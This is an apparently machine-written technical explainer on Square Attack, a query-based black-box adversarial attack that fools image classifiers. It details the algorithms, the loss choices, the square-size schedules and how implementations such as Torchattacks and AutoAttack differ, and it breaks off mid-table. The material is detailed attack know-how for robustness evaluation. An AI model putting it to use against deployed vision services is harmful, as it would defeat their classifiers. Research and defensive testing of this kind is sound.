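# Square Attack: how its random search works, what is proved about it, and what the experiments show

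## The problem: fooling a classifier that returns only scores

Square Attack is an algorithm that makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. It needs no access to the classifier's weights. It submits altered copies of the image, reads the scores the classifier returns, and keeps an alteration whenever it moves the scores towards an error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Square Attack*. Researchers still compare new attacks with it, as Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) did in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*.

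Researchers have studied the underlying weakness since the early 2010s. A neural network may classify ordinary photographs well and still fail on copies that a person can hardly tell from the originals. Such a copy is an adversarial example. For an exact definition, write an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A classifier f turns x into K scores, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose that answer is the true class y. An altered image x̂ is then an adversarial example for x, within a budget ε, if its highest-scoring class is anything other than y, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, and if all its values still lie between 0 and 1. (A targeted attack has the harder job of producing one particular wrong class.)

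The budget depends on how one measures the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 0.05, every value in the image may move at once by up to a twentieth of its range, about 13 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so changing one value more leaves less room to change the others. An L2 budget of 5 allows 25 values to move from 0 to 1, or every value of a 224×224 colour image to move by about 0.013. Moving every value of that image by 0.05, as the L-infinity budget allows, would give an L2 length of about 19.4.

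The attacker's access to the classifier matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the network itself and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which each pixel value should move. A score-based black-box attacker sees only the score of each class for each image submitted. Some services return only the winning label, and a separate literature covers attacks on those. Each image submitted to the classifier counts as one query, and queries cost money. Google's commercial image-recognition service charged $1.50 per thousand images when Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) attacked it in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, so 10,000 queries on a single photograph would have cost $15.

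Score-based attacks are also useful to people who have the classifier's weights. Some defences make the gradients unreliable without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. An attack that follows the gradients then makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Score-based attacks avoid this problem because they don't use gradients.

### The margin, and how to count success

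The attacker needs a number that shows whether a candidate is an improvement. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin loss: the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive while the classifier is right, and misclassification begins when it falls below zero. Take a picture of a cat and a classifier with three classes:

| Image submitted | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Decision |
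|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | starting point |
| Candidate 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | keep |
| Candidate 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | discard |
| Candidate 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | keep and stop: "fox" |

Candidate 2 shows why the choice of loss matters. It lowered the cat score and also the probability of "cat", which fell from 0.53 to 0.51 when the scores are converted to probabilities with the standard softmax function. An attack that minimizes that probability would have accepted the step. An attack on the margin rejects it, because the dog score fell further than the cat score and the margin rose. Candidate 3 then succeeds through a different class from the one that had been closest, which the margin allows for automatically.

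An attack's failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that it fails to break, while robust accuracy divides the same count by all test images. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right, and the attack breaks 780 of those within its query limit, commonly 10,000 queries. The failure rate is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%, and robust accuracy is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist.

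Average and median query counts usually cover only successful attacks, a convention that Krone and colleagues also follow. This makes weak attacks look more efficient than they are, because their averages leave out the hard images that stronger attacks need many queries to break. For one of their comparisons, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recomputed the counts on the images that every competing attack had broken.

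### Random search

The rule in the table (propose a change, compare, keep it or discard it) is random search, which the engineer L. A. Rastrigin described in 1963. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, give his version. From the current point x, draw a step δ uniformly from the directions of a sphere with fixed radius. Then

x_next = x + δ if L(x + δ) < L(x), and x_next = x otherwise,

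where L is the quantity to minimize. The rule uses no gradient. It needs only the ability to evaluate L and to tell which of two values is smaller.

This is different from drawing independent points inside the permitted region and keeping the best one, though the name could suggest otherwise. Solis and Wets prove that sampling which never permanently neglects any part of the region will, with probability 1, get arbitrarily close to the best attainable value, but their theorem gives no useful bound on how long this takes. Local methods such as Rastrigin's have no such guarantee in general and can get stuck, but each step builds on the progress of earlier ones.

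A rough calculation shows how much keeping the gains helps. It assumes that the loss is linear near the image, that all d values matter equally, and that each value moves up or down by the full ε. The best choice of directions gives the maximum reduction in the loss. With a random choice, the effects mostly cancel, and the reduction is typically about 1/√d of the maximum. For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so even the best of 10,000 independent random choices achieves only about 1% of the maximum. An attack could instead start from one random choice and use the same 10,000 queries to reverse one value at a time, keeping the reversals that help. About half do, which brings the reduction to 6.6% of the maximum, better than with independent choices but still small.

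### Why dimension is the obstacle

Each query returns only a handful of numbers, but the attacker has to choose 150,528 values. Rastrigin's method has this problem too. In tests on a simple bowl-shaped function, Solis and Wets found that the number of function evaluations related random searches needed grew in proportion to the number of variables, at roughly 33 to 40 per variable. They tested at most ten variables, but if the same proportion held for an image, the search would take around five million queries.

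The attacker does not need to find a precise minimum. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly, chose the remaining signs at random, and moved each image one step of 0.05 in the resulting direction. More than 60% of the images were misclassified. In the linear calculation above, 20% correct signs give 20% of the maximum reduction, and finding them would take about 30,000 queries at one value per query. An attack that could settle many values with a single query would need far fewer.

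The earliest score-based attacks mostly tried to estimate the gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used finite differences. It raised one value in the image slightly, then lowered it slightly, and divided the difference in the loss by the distance between the two points. A full gradient for a 299×299 colour image would take 536,406 queries, so *ZOO* updated only a few coordinates at a time. Later methods probed random directions that change all the values together. Ilyas and colleagues also reused the previous step's estimate and treated neighbouring pixels alike, because gradients at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

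Other attacks skip the gradient and test changes directly, one pixel or one basis direction at a time. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan first made strong changes to single random pixels, then used a greedy local search. SimBA, by Guo and colleagues, picks from a set of perpendicular directions (single colour values, or low-frequency cosine waves across the image), tries adding the direction and then subtracting it, and keeps whichever change lowers the probability of the true class. More recently, *GreedyPixel* (2025) tests pixels one by one in an order suggested by a surrogate model.

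SimBA is similar to Square Attack but has two limitations. Its steps are all perpendicular to one another, so T accepted steps of size s give a perturbation of length s√T. With the step of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues chose, the perturbation needs 625 accepted steps to reach an L2 length of 5, so for most of the run the attack uses only a fraction of the length it is allowed. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that SimBA cannot undo a poor step, because every later direction is perpendicular to that step.

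### Corners: from amounts to signs

Under an L-infinity budget, an attacker can shrink the problem before searching, by considering only changes of −ε or +ε to each input value. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) starts from the linear approximation that gradient attacks use. If g is the gradient of the margin, a small change δ alters the margin by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. The L-infinity budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can minimize each term by itself, and the minimum is always at one end of the range. With g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.05, the best change is (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05), which lowers the margin by 0.021. The third value moves by the full 0.05 even though it contributes only 0.001 of that decrease.

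The L-infinity ball is a cube in d dimensions, and its corners are the points where every value has moved by exactly ε. The argument is exact only for linear functions, and neural networks are not linear, so Moon and colleagues tested it experimentally. They used projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back into the ball. They ran it until it converged on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Most of the resulting changes were at −ε or +ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. The tendency toward corners is therefore well supported by experiment but not proved for neural networks. Some corners are also out of reach because image values cannot exceed 1. For example, a value of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, even when ε is larger.

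The attacker no longer has to choose how far to move each value, only in which direction. That leaves 2^d combinations, far too many to try, but each choice is now binary and every candidate uses the full budget. Under an L2 budget, the attacker needs sizes as well as signs, because the L2 ball is round and the best linear step changes each value in proportion to its gradient.

Several attacks exploited the similarity of neighbouring pixels by choosing signs over a fixed grid of tiles. On ImageNet, Moon and colleagues began with an 8×8 grid in three colour channels, which leaves 192 signs to choose. Their attack flips the signs of tiles greedily and then splits each tile into four. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), treated the task as a search for the signs of the gradient. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, in *Yet another but more efficient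 black-box adversarial attack* (2019), chose the tile values with evolution strategies, which sample candidates from a distribution and shift it towards the better ones. They also found that a single random tiled pattern, with no search, was often enough to fool a convolutional network.

### What Square Attack changed

Square Attack keeps the tiles, the corners and Rastrigin's rule, but drops the grid. Each proposal recolours one square anywhere in the image. A square 50 pixels wide can take 175² = 30,625 positions in a 224×224 image, whereas a grid of tiles that size has room for 16. Squares from different steps can overlap, so a later proposal can repaint part of an earlier one. The squares shrink on a preset schedule, so the search makes coarse changes first and fine ones later, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. Each candidate uses the full budget, apart from what the attack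 loses by clipping values to the valid range. Under L-infinity the perturbation moves between corners of the cube, and under L2 it stays on the surface of the ball.

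## The L-infinity attack step by step

Andriushchenko and colleagues present the attack as two algorithms. Algorithm 1 is the random search, which the L-infinity and L2 versions share, and Algorithm 2 draws the random square for the L-infinity version. The listings below give both in plain notation, with the starting step written as in the released code. The image is w pixels wide and high and has c colour channels, ε is the budget, L is the margin loss, and N is the maximum number of iterations.

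Algorithm 1, the search:

```
x̂    ← x + random vertical stripes of ±ε, clipped to [0, 1]
best ← L(f(x̂), y)
i    ← 1
while i < N and x̂ is not adversarial:
    h     ← side of the square at iteration i, from the size schedule
    δ     ← random update from Algorithm 2
    x_new ← x̂ + δ, clipped to within ε of x and to [0, 1]
    new   ← L(f(x_new), y)
    if new < best:  x̂ ← x_new,  best ← new
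    i     ← i + 1
```

Algorithm 2, the random square:

```
δ    ← zeros, one for every pixel and channel
r, s ← two whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0, 1, ..., w − h
for each channel:
    ρ ← +2ε or −2ε, with equal chance
    set δ to ρ in rows r+1 to r+h and columns s+1 to s+h
```

### Starting from stripes

The search starts by adding vertical stripes to the original image. For each colour channel of each column, it randomly picks +ε or −ε and adds it to every pixel in that column. A colour image 224 pixels wide therefore needs 672 random signs. Each column gets one of eight possible colour shifts, so about one in eight has the same shift as the column to its left. Almost every value is then exactly ε away from the original, which puts the search at a corner of the cube from its first query. The exceptions are values so close to 0 or 1 that the full shift would take them outside the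 valid range.

The attack uses its first query to submit the striped image, whose margin becomes the starting value that later candidates must improve on. If the stripes alone fool the classifier, the attack ends. If they raise the margin above that of the clean photograph, the attack still keeps them, because it never compares later candidates with the clean photograph. According to a comment in the released code, vertical stripes worked best for untargeted attacks. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) attributes the choice to earlier empirical findings.

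### Drawing a square

Each later query tests one square. If the schedule has set the side h to 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the attack picks one of 30,625 positions uniformly at random and one of eight colours, which gives 245,000 possible proposals.

The search chooses each square's position uniformly, so it changes the middle of the image far more often than the borders, where the original stripes tend to survive. A pixel near the middle lies inside 2,500 of the 30,625 possible squares, so about 8% of proposals cover it, while the pixel in the top left corner lies inside only one.

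The colour comes from one random sign per channel. If red and blue get +2ε and green gets −2ε, the whole square shifts towards magenta. Every pixel in the square receives the same three signs, and this makes it a one-sign square. (The variant in the convergence proof draws a separate sign for each pixel and channel.)

The two grids below show the sign of the perturbation at each pixel in a small part of a greyscale image, five rows high and eight columns wide. A plus means that the pixel's current value is x + ε, and a minus means that it is x − ε. The left grid shows the initial stripes. The right grid shows the same pixels after the attack has accepted a 3×3 square with a positive sign.

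```
+ − − + − + + −        + − − + − + + −
+ − − + − + + −        + − + + + + + −
+ − − + − + + −        + − + + + + + −
+ − − + − + + −        + − + + + + + −
+ − − + − + + −        + − − + − + + −
```

Only six of the nine values changed, because the middle column was already positive. When the background is random stripes, a proposal changes on average half the values it covers. For a square 50 pixels wide in a colour image, that is about 3,750 values, all tested with one query.

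### Why the update is 2ε

The attack can use an update of 2ε because clipping keeps every value within ε of the original. Suppose a value was originally x = 0.50, the budget is ε = 0.05, and an earlier step has lowered the value to 0.45. Adding 0.10 gives 0.55, the top of the permitted range. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0.35, which is below the range, so clipping returns it to 0.45. The table adds a very bright pixel, whose value must also be clipped to at most 1.

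| Original | Current | Update | Sum | Clipped to within ε | Clipped to [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The same thing happens for any value. The permitted range runs from x − ε to x + ε and is 2ε wide, so adding 2ε to any value in it reaches or passes the top, and subtracting 2ε reaches or passes the bottom. Clipping then sets the value to exactly x + ε or x − ε, or to 1 or 0 if the image's own limits come first. A smaller update would not always reach the end of the range. For example, adding ε to a value at x − ε would return it to x, in the middle of the range, and the search would leave the corners.

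The result depends only on the original value and the new sign, so each new square overwrites earlier changes instead of adding to them, and a later proposal can fully undo an earlier one. The code that Andriushchenko and colleagues released uses this shortcut. It writes +ε or −ε into the stored perturbation, adds that to the original image, and clips once to [0, 1]. Torchattacks, a widely used Python library of attacks, follows the printed algorithm and adds ±2ε before clipping twice. Both methods produce the same images.

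The clipping is the projection in Algorithm 1, which moves an image to the nearest permitted one. In the L-infinity case, each value has its own interval, so clipping each value separately gives that nearest image, and the order of the two clips doesn't matter. The L2 constraint limits the total length of the perturbation across all values, so its updates need a different construction.

### Comparing and stopping

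The attack accepts the new image only if its margin is strictly lower than the best so far. Between queries it stores the original image, the current image and the best margin, but it keeps no record of rejected squares and does not learn which regions or colours have worked. The only setting that changes during the run is the size of the square, which does not depend on which images were accepted.

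The attack uses only the order of two margins, so multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change its behavior. When a classifier returns softmax probabilities instead of raw scores, an attacker can still recover the exact margin by taking logarithms, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores.

The loop ends as soon as the margin is no longer positive or the queries run out. The attack does not push a successful image further past the boundary, so the classifier may score the wrong class only slightly above the correct one. In the released code, the initial striped image counts towards the query limit, so a 10,000-query run can try up to 9,999 squares. Torchattacks does not count the striped image, so the same limit allows 10,000 squares and 10,001 queries in total.

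### Proposals that change nothing

A random square can match the perturbation already in place. In the grid above, a 2×2 square inside the positive patch would change nothing if its sign were also positive. The classifier would return the same margin, so the strict comparison would reject the candidate and the query would be wasted.

A new square can match what it covers only if it lands entirely on an area of one colour. The chance of a match is then one in eight for a colour image and one in two for a greyscale image. Matches are rare early in a run, because a wide square covers many different stripes. They become more likely later, when small squares fall inside patches left by larger ones.

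Andriushchenko and colleagues' code avoids submitting a candidate identical to the current image, although Algorithm 2 has no step for this. Before submitting a candidate, the program compares the repainted window with the current one. If every value is the same, it draws new signs for the same window and checks again. A change in a single value is enough to pass. Redrawing uses no queries because it doesn't run the classifier. When the window is a single colour, this leaves seven equally likely alternatives in a colour image and only the opposite sign in a greyscale image.

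Torchattacks has no such check, so up to an eighth of its queries on single-coloured windows are wasted in a colour image, and up to half in a greyscale one. Adding the check would be awkward because the library draws one square, with one position and one colour, and applies it to every image in the batch that it has not yet attacked successfully. A square that repeats the existing colour in one image may change another. The released code draws a separate square for each image.

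Sharing squares does not bias the attack on any single image, since each image still gets a uniformly random sequence. But it correlates the results across a batch. A poor sequence weakens the attack on all the images at once, so an average over 1,000 images is less precise than it would be with 1,000 independent runs. Both programs also set the random seed to 0 by default, so repeating a run with the same settings does not show how much the results depend on chance.

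Both programs also choose the square's position slightly differently from Algorithm 2. The algorithm draws the offset from 0 to w − h inclusive, but the programs' random-integer functions exclude the upper end. A square 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image therefore has 174 possible offsets in each direction instead of 175. Squares never reach the bottom row or the right-hand column, which keep their original stripes throughout the attack. That row and column make up 0.9% of the pixels in a 224×224 image and 6% in a 32×32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10. This probably weakens the attack very little, but someone who reimplements the attack from the listings will get slightly different behaviour.

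### The size schedule

The size fraction p is the share of the image that the square covers, and it determines the length of the square's side. For a w × w image, the side is √(p·w²) pixels, rounded to the nearest whole number and never less than one. For p = 0.05 and w = 224, this is √2,508.8, which rounds to 50 pixels.

In a run of 10,000 iterations, the schedule halves p at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each halving divides the square's side by about 1.4, and all eight divide it by 16. The last column of the table, calculated from the schedule, gives the average number of times each pixel is repainted in a stage's proposals, including those the attack rejects.

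| Iterations | Share of image covered | Side in pixels | Proposals per average pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 5% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10–50 | 2.5% | 35 | 1.0 |
| 50–200 | 1.25% | 25 | 1.9 |
| 200–1,000 | 0.63% | 18 | 5.2 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0.31% | 13 | 3.4 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 0.16% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 0.08% | 6 | 1.4 |
| 6,000–8,000 | 0.04% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 8,000–10,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 0.4 |

The attack uses its largest squares for only ten iterations. Over a full run, it proposes a new colour for the average pixel about 17.5 times, and nearly half of those proposals come in the first 1,000 iterations. The last 4,000 iterations, with squares 4 and then 3 pixels wide, include only one proposal for the average pixel. The attack never works through the whole image at the finest scale, because the 2,000 nine-pixel squares of the final stage could cover at most 36% of a 224×224 image even if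 none overlapped.

The halving points scale with the query limit, so Yatsura and colleagues list them as percentages of it: 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the attack makes its last halving at query 800 and finishes with squares 3 pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000, the squares are still 18 pixels wide at query 1,000. The success rate at query 1,000 of a 10,000-query run therefore doesn't measure what the attack can do with a limit of 1,000.

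The halving points are the same for every dataset, so the starting fraction is the setting to tune. Yatsura and colleagues report that the original authors suggested several values for CIFAR-10, with 0.3 as the default. Yatsura's group regards the elaborate schedule as a sign of considerable manual design, and trained a small network to choose the square sizes instead.

### Two programs, two other schedules

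Comparing published results for Square Attack requires knowing which schedule produced them. Many come from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's package, which combines Square Attack with other attacks as a standard test of defences. According to Yatsura and colleagues, AutoAttack starts at p = 0.8 and runs for 5,000 queries, but halves p at the points set for a 10,000-query run. The run therefore ends before the halvings at 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and p finishes at 1/64 of its starting value instead of 1/256.

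Torchattacks has the same default starting value of p and query limit, and its documentation cites AutoAttack's code. By default, though, it rescales the halving points to the query limit, as the original schedule does. It also adds a halving at iteration 500 of 10,000, so p ends at 1/512 of its starting value. The extra halving may well come from AutoAttack's code, although the description by Yatsura and colleagues does not include it.

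The table shows the side of the square in a 32×32 image for three attacks, any of which a paper could describe as "Square Attack with 5,000 queries". The sides follow from each program's rule, and the column for the original schedule assumes the CIFAR-10 default of 0.3.

| Query | Original schedule, p = 0.3 | AutoAttack, p = 0.8 | Torchattacks, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first square | 18 | 29 | 29 |
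| 300 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If AutoAttack also halves at 500, its last three entries become 5, 4 and 3. In either case, it uses larger squares than the other two for most of the run, and its squares never shrink to single pixels. Torchattacks has an option to turn off the rescaling, which keeps the 10,000-iteration halving points for a run of any length.

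The larger starting fraction also means that a single accepted square can paint over most of the stripes. A square of side 29 covers 82% of a 32×32 image, so if the attack accepts one, it continues from a perturbation that is nearly a single flat colour. At p = 0.05, an accepted first square replaces a twentieth of the stripes and leaves the rest for later squares to modify.

### Aiming at a chosen class

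In a targeted attack on a class t, the search, the squares and the schedule can stay as they are, and only the loss has to change. The obvious choice is to turn the margin round and minimize the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. This falls below zero exactly when the classifier answers t. Andriushchenko and colleagues nevertheless use the cross-entropy loss for targeted attacks, for the sake of query efficiency:

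L(f(x̂), t) = −f_t(x̂) + log( exp f₁(x̂) + … + exp f_K(x̂) ).

This equals minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the target.

The two losses react differently to the classes that stand in the way. The turned-round margin depends on only two scores at a time, the target's and that of its strongest rival. Cross-entropy depends on all of them. Suppose the target has a score of 1 and its three rivals have 5, 4 and 4:

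| Candidate | Target | Rivals | Targeted margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 1 | 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.56 |
| Weaker rivals fall | 1 | 5, 3, 3 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Strongest rival falls | 1 | 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 3.88 |

In the second row, the scores of two rivals have fallen, which leaves the target less to make up later. The targeted margin has not changed, so an attack that minimized it would reject the square. Cross-entropy falls from 4.56 to 4.25, so Square Attack keeps the square. In the third row, the strongest rival's score drops by 2 points, but the margin improves by only 1 because another rival, with a score of 4, is now the strongest.

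An untargeted attack has much less need to track every class. It succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the true one, so it makes sense to track only the closest. A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes has to raise its target above all 999 others, so progress against the lower-scoring ones counts even when it does not yet change the margin.

With cross-entropy, the loss that decides whether to keep a square no longer also decides whether the attack has succeeded. A candidate can give the target class the highest score and still raise the loss. Suppose the target has a score of 2.0, one rival has 2.1 and two others have −5. The target ranks just below the first rival, with a probability of 0.47 and a cross-entropy of 0.75. If a square moves all three rivals to 1.9, the target ranks first, but its probability falls to 0.27 because three other classes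 now have similar scores, and the cross-entropy rises to 1.31.

The released code would discard that square, because it accepts a candidate only if the loss falls. Torchattacks would stop there with a success, because it also accepts a candidate if the classifier now gives the answer the attacker wants. The two rules always agree when the loss is the margin, since any candidate that brings a positive margin down to zero or below has also lowered it. Torchattacks uses the margin by default even for targeted attacks, so a user who wants the targeted attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe has to select cross-entropy.

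## The L2 attack and its results

The L-infinity attack can change one square without affecting the rest of the image, because every value has its own limit of ε. An L2 budget covers all the values together, so with ε = 5, the squared changes can sum to at most 25. Once the sum reaches 25, the attack can strengthen the perturbation in one place only by weakening it elsewhere.

Square Attack takes the budget for a new square from one other part of the image. It would be simplest to add the square and then scale the whole perturbation back down to length ε, but every proposal would then slightly change every part of the perturbation, and the update would no longer be local.

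The L2 updates also don't use a flat colour. Successful L2 perturbations tend to be uneven, with large changes to some pixels and very small changes to many others, as the linear approximation predicts, so each update concentrates its changes around two points. SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, instead changes every value by the same small amount under an L2 budget.

### Moving the budget between two windows

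Algorithm 3 draws the update for the L2 attack. The random search around it and the preset size schedule stay the same, except that the size fraction p starts at 0.1 instead of 0.05 and the side h never falls below 3 pixels. In the listing, ν is the current perturbation, and ν(W) is its part inside window W in the colour channel being updated.

```
ν      ← x̂ − x
W1, W2 ← two h × h windows at random positions
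unused ← ε² − ‖ν‖²
η*     ← η / ‖η‖
for each channel:
    ρ     ← +1 or −1, with equal chance
    mix   ← ρ·η* + ν(W1) / ‖ν(W1)‖
    avail ← √( ‖ν(W1 ∪ W2)‖² + unused / c )
    ν(W2) ← 0
    ν(W1) ← avail · mix / ‖mix‖
δ      ← x + ν − x̂
```

In each channel, the attack erases the perturbation in window W2 and uses the freed budget in window W1. The squared L2 norms add, so if the windows don't overlap and their perturbations have norms of 0.3 and 0.4, the new perturbation in W1 has norm √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 before any unused budget is added. The "unused" term restores budget lost to earlier clipping.

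The attack computes the new content of W1 by scaling the old content to length 1, adding the pattern η*, which also has length 1, and rescaling the sum to the available length. The old content and the pattern therefore have equal weight, however strong the old content was. If they are perpendicular, the result points 45 degrees away from each. An accepted L2 proposal usually keeps part of the earlier perturbation in W1 and erases all of it in W2, whereas an L-infinity square overwrites everything it covers.

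Each proposal changes two windows at once, so a helpful pattern in W1 is rejected if erasing W2 weakens the attack more than the pattern strengthens it. As the perturbation improves, it probably becomes harder to find a window that can be erased without weakening the attack much.

The L2 attack can move its perturbation budget freely between parts of the image, but hardly at all between colour channels. Each channel of the perturbation keeps its squared L2 norm, apart from what is lost to clipping, which the algorithm divides equally among the channels. If a classifier is much more sensitive to green than to blue, the attack has no direct way to put more of the budget into green.

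### The pattern η

The building block of η is a rectangle with one peak. Take a rectangle of h₁ × h₂ pixels, with h₁ at least as large as h₂, and let n be half of h₁, rounded down. For each pixel, let m be its distance from the centre, counted in square rings (the larger of its row distance and its column distance). The formula that Andriushchenko's group gives then amounts to

η = 1/(m+1)² + 1/(m+2)² + … + 1/(n+1)².

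In a 5×5 square, n is 2. The centre has m = 0 and gets 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 1.361. The eight pixels around it get 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.361, and the sixteen pixels of the outer ring get 1/9 = 0.111:

```
0.111  0.111  0.111  0.111  0.111
0.111  0.361  0.361  0.361  0.111
0.111  0.361  1.361  0.361  0.111
0.111  0.361  0.361  0.361  0.111
0.111  0.111  0.111  0.111  0.111
```

The squares of these values add up to 3.093, so the pattern has a length of 1.759. The centre pixel accounts for 60% of the squared length. Larger squares are similarly concentrated. In a single-peak pattern 71 pixels wide, the middle 25 pixels cover 0.5% of the area but account for nearly half of the squared length. The values fall towards the edge but never reach zero.

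The attack itself uses two such peaks with opposite signs. It divides the window into two halves, fills one with a single-peak rectangle, and fills the other with the negative of one. For h = 5, the halves are two and three columns wide:

```
0.111  0.111  −0.111  −0.111  −0.111
0.361  0.361  −0.361  −0.361  −0.361
0.361  1.361  −0.361  −1.361  −0.361
0.361  0.361  −0.361  −0.361  −0.361
0.111  0.111  −0.111  −0.111  −0.111
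```

Half the time, the attack turns the pattern on its side, so that one peak lies above the other. The random sign ρ then sets which peak is positive, separately for each channel, so a colour window has sixteen possible patterns. The attack also chooses where to place two windows, so there are about nine billion different proposals in the first stage on a 224×224 image, compared with 245,000 for the first L-infinity square.

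### Starting from a grid

The L2 attack starts with a 5×5 grid of tiles covering the image instead of stripes. Each tile contains the two-peak pattern. The attack then scales the whole perturbation to length ε and clips the result to valid image values.

In the Torchattacks code, each tile of a 224×224 image is 44 pixels wide, which leaves a two-pixel border with no perturbation. Every tile gets a random sign in each channel, so a colour image has 75 signs. The 75 pieces all have the same L2 norm, 5/√75 or about 0.58 when ε = 5, so each channel starts with a third of the squared budget before clipping.

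### Why the perturbation has length exactly ε

Proposition 1 in the paper states that after each update, before clipping, the perturbation has an L2 length of exactly ε: ‖x̂ + δ − x‖₂ = ε. The proof only requires adding up squared lengths.

In each channel, the algorithm changes only the windows W1 and W2, whose combined squared length starts at ‖ν(W1 ∪ W2)‖². It sets W2 to zero and gives W1 a squared length of ‖ν(W1 ∪ W2)‖² + unused/c, so the channel's squared length grows by unused/c. Over all c channels, the growth is "unused", which equals ε² − ‖ν‖², so the total rises from ‖ν‖² to ε².

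In this example, ε = 5, so ε² = 25. Earlier clipping has left the current perturbation with a squared length of 24.4, so the unused budget is 0.6, or 0.2 for each of three channels. The windows do not overlap, and all entries are squared lengths.

| Channel | Outside the windows | Old W1 | Old W2 | Refund | New W1 | New W2 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 8.2 |
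| Green | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Blue | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 8.5 |

The new totals add up to 25.0. The argument does not depend on the shape of η, so the result holds for any pattern used in its place.

The proof also covers overlapping windows, provided the algorithm erases W2 before it writes to W1. In the opposite order, it would erase part of what it had just written. About half of all pairs overlap at the start of the attack, when the windows are 71 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image.

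Both denominators in the listing must also be nonzero. The old content of W1 can be zero, because accepted proposals leave empty windows and a smaller W1 may later fall inside one. Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator, so an empty W1 receives the new pattern.

Clipping comes last and can only shorten the perturbation, because it moves any value it changes back towards the original image. If a pixel has an original value of 0.95 and the update raises it by 0.20, clipping stops it at 1.00, and its contribution to the squared length falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. The clipped image therefore stays within the L2 ball and needs no further projection. If the search accepts it, the next proposal can use the freed part of the L2 budget elsewhere in the image.

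### Variants of the algorithm

Unlike the printed algorithm, Torchattacks adds one pixel to the window's side when the schedule gives an even number. For example, with p = 0.1 and a 224-pixel image, the schedule gives a side of 4 pixels after eight halvings of p, and Torchattacks uses 5. The peak of η lies at position ⌊h/2⌋ + 1 along the window's long direction, which is the middle only when h is odd.

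A second difference affects colour images and has larger consequences. Algorithm 3 measures the perturbation's length in the two windows separately for each channel. Torchattacks measures all the channels together and then gives that combined length to every channel. Suppose the two windows hold 10% of ε² and clipping has removed nothing. Under Algorithm 3, W1 ends up with that 10%. Under Torchattacks, W1 gets 30%, which together with the 90% outside the windows makes 120%. Torchattacks then scales the whole perturbation back to length ε, which leaves 25% in W1 and 75% elsewhere.

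So each accepted proposal in Torchattacks takes budget from the entire image as well as from W2, and the perturbation gathers in recently painted windows faster than it would in the original algorithm. The final perturbation still stays within the budget, so any adversarial example Torchattacks finds is valid. But its query counts for colour images may not match the published ones. For greyscale images, the two calculations give the same result.

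Moving a shared budget also works for the L1 norm, which sums the absolute sizes of all the changes. *Mind the box* (2021) adapts Algorithm 3 by computing every normalization in the L1 norm. It also triples the square update and projects the result back into the set of permitted images. Projection onto an L1 ball shrinks all changes by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero, so the larger updates leave fewer values altered. The adapted attack outperformed earlier black-box L1 attacks on a variety of models, often by a clear margin.

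### Which parts of the design matter

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the L2 design on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by changing one part at a time and counting the queries.

| Update in W1 | Average queries |
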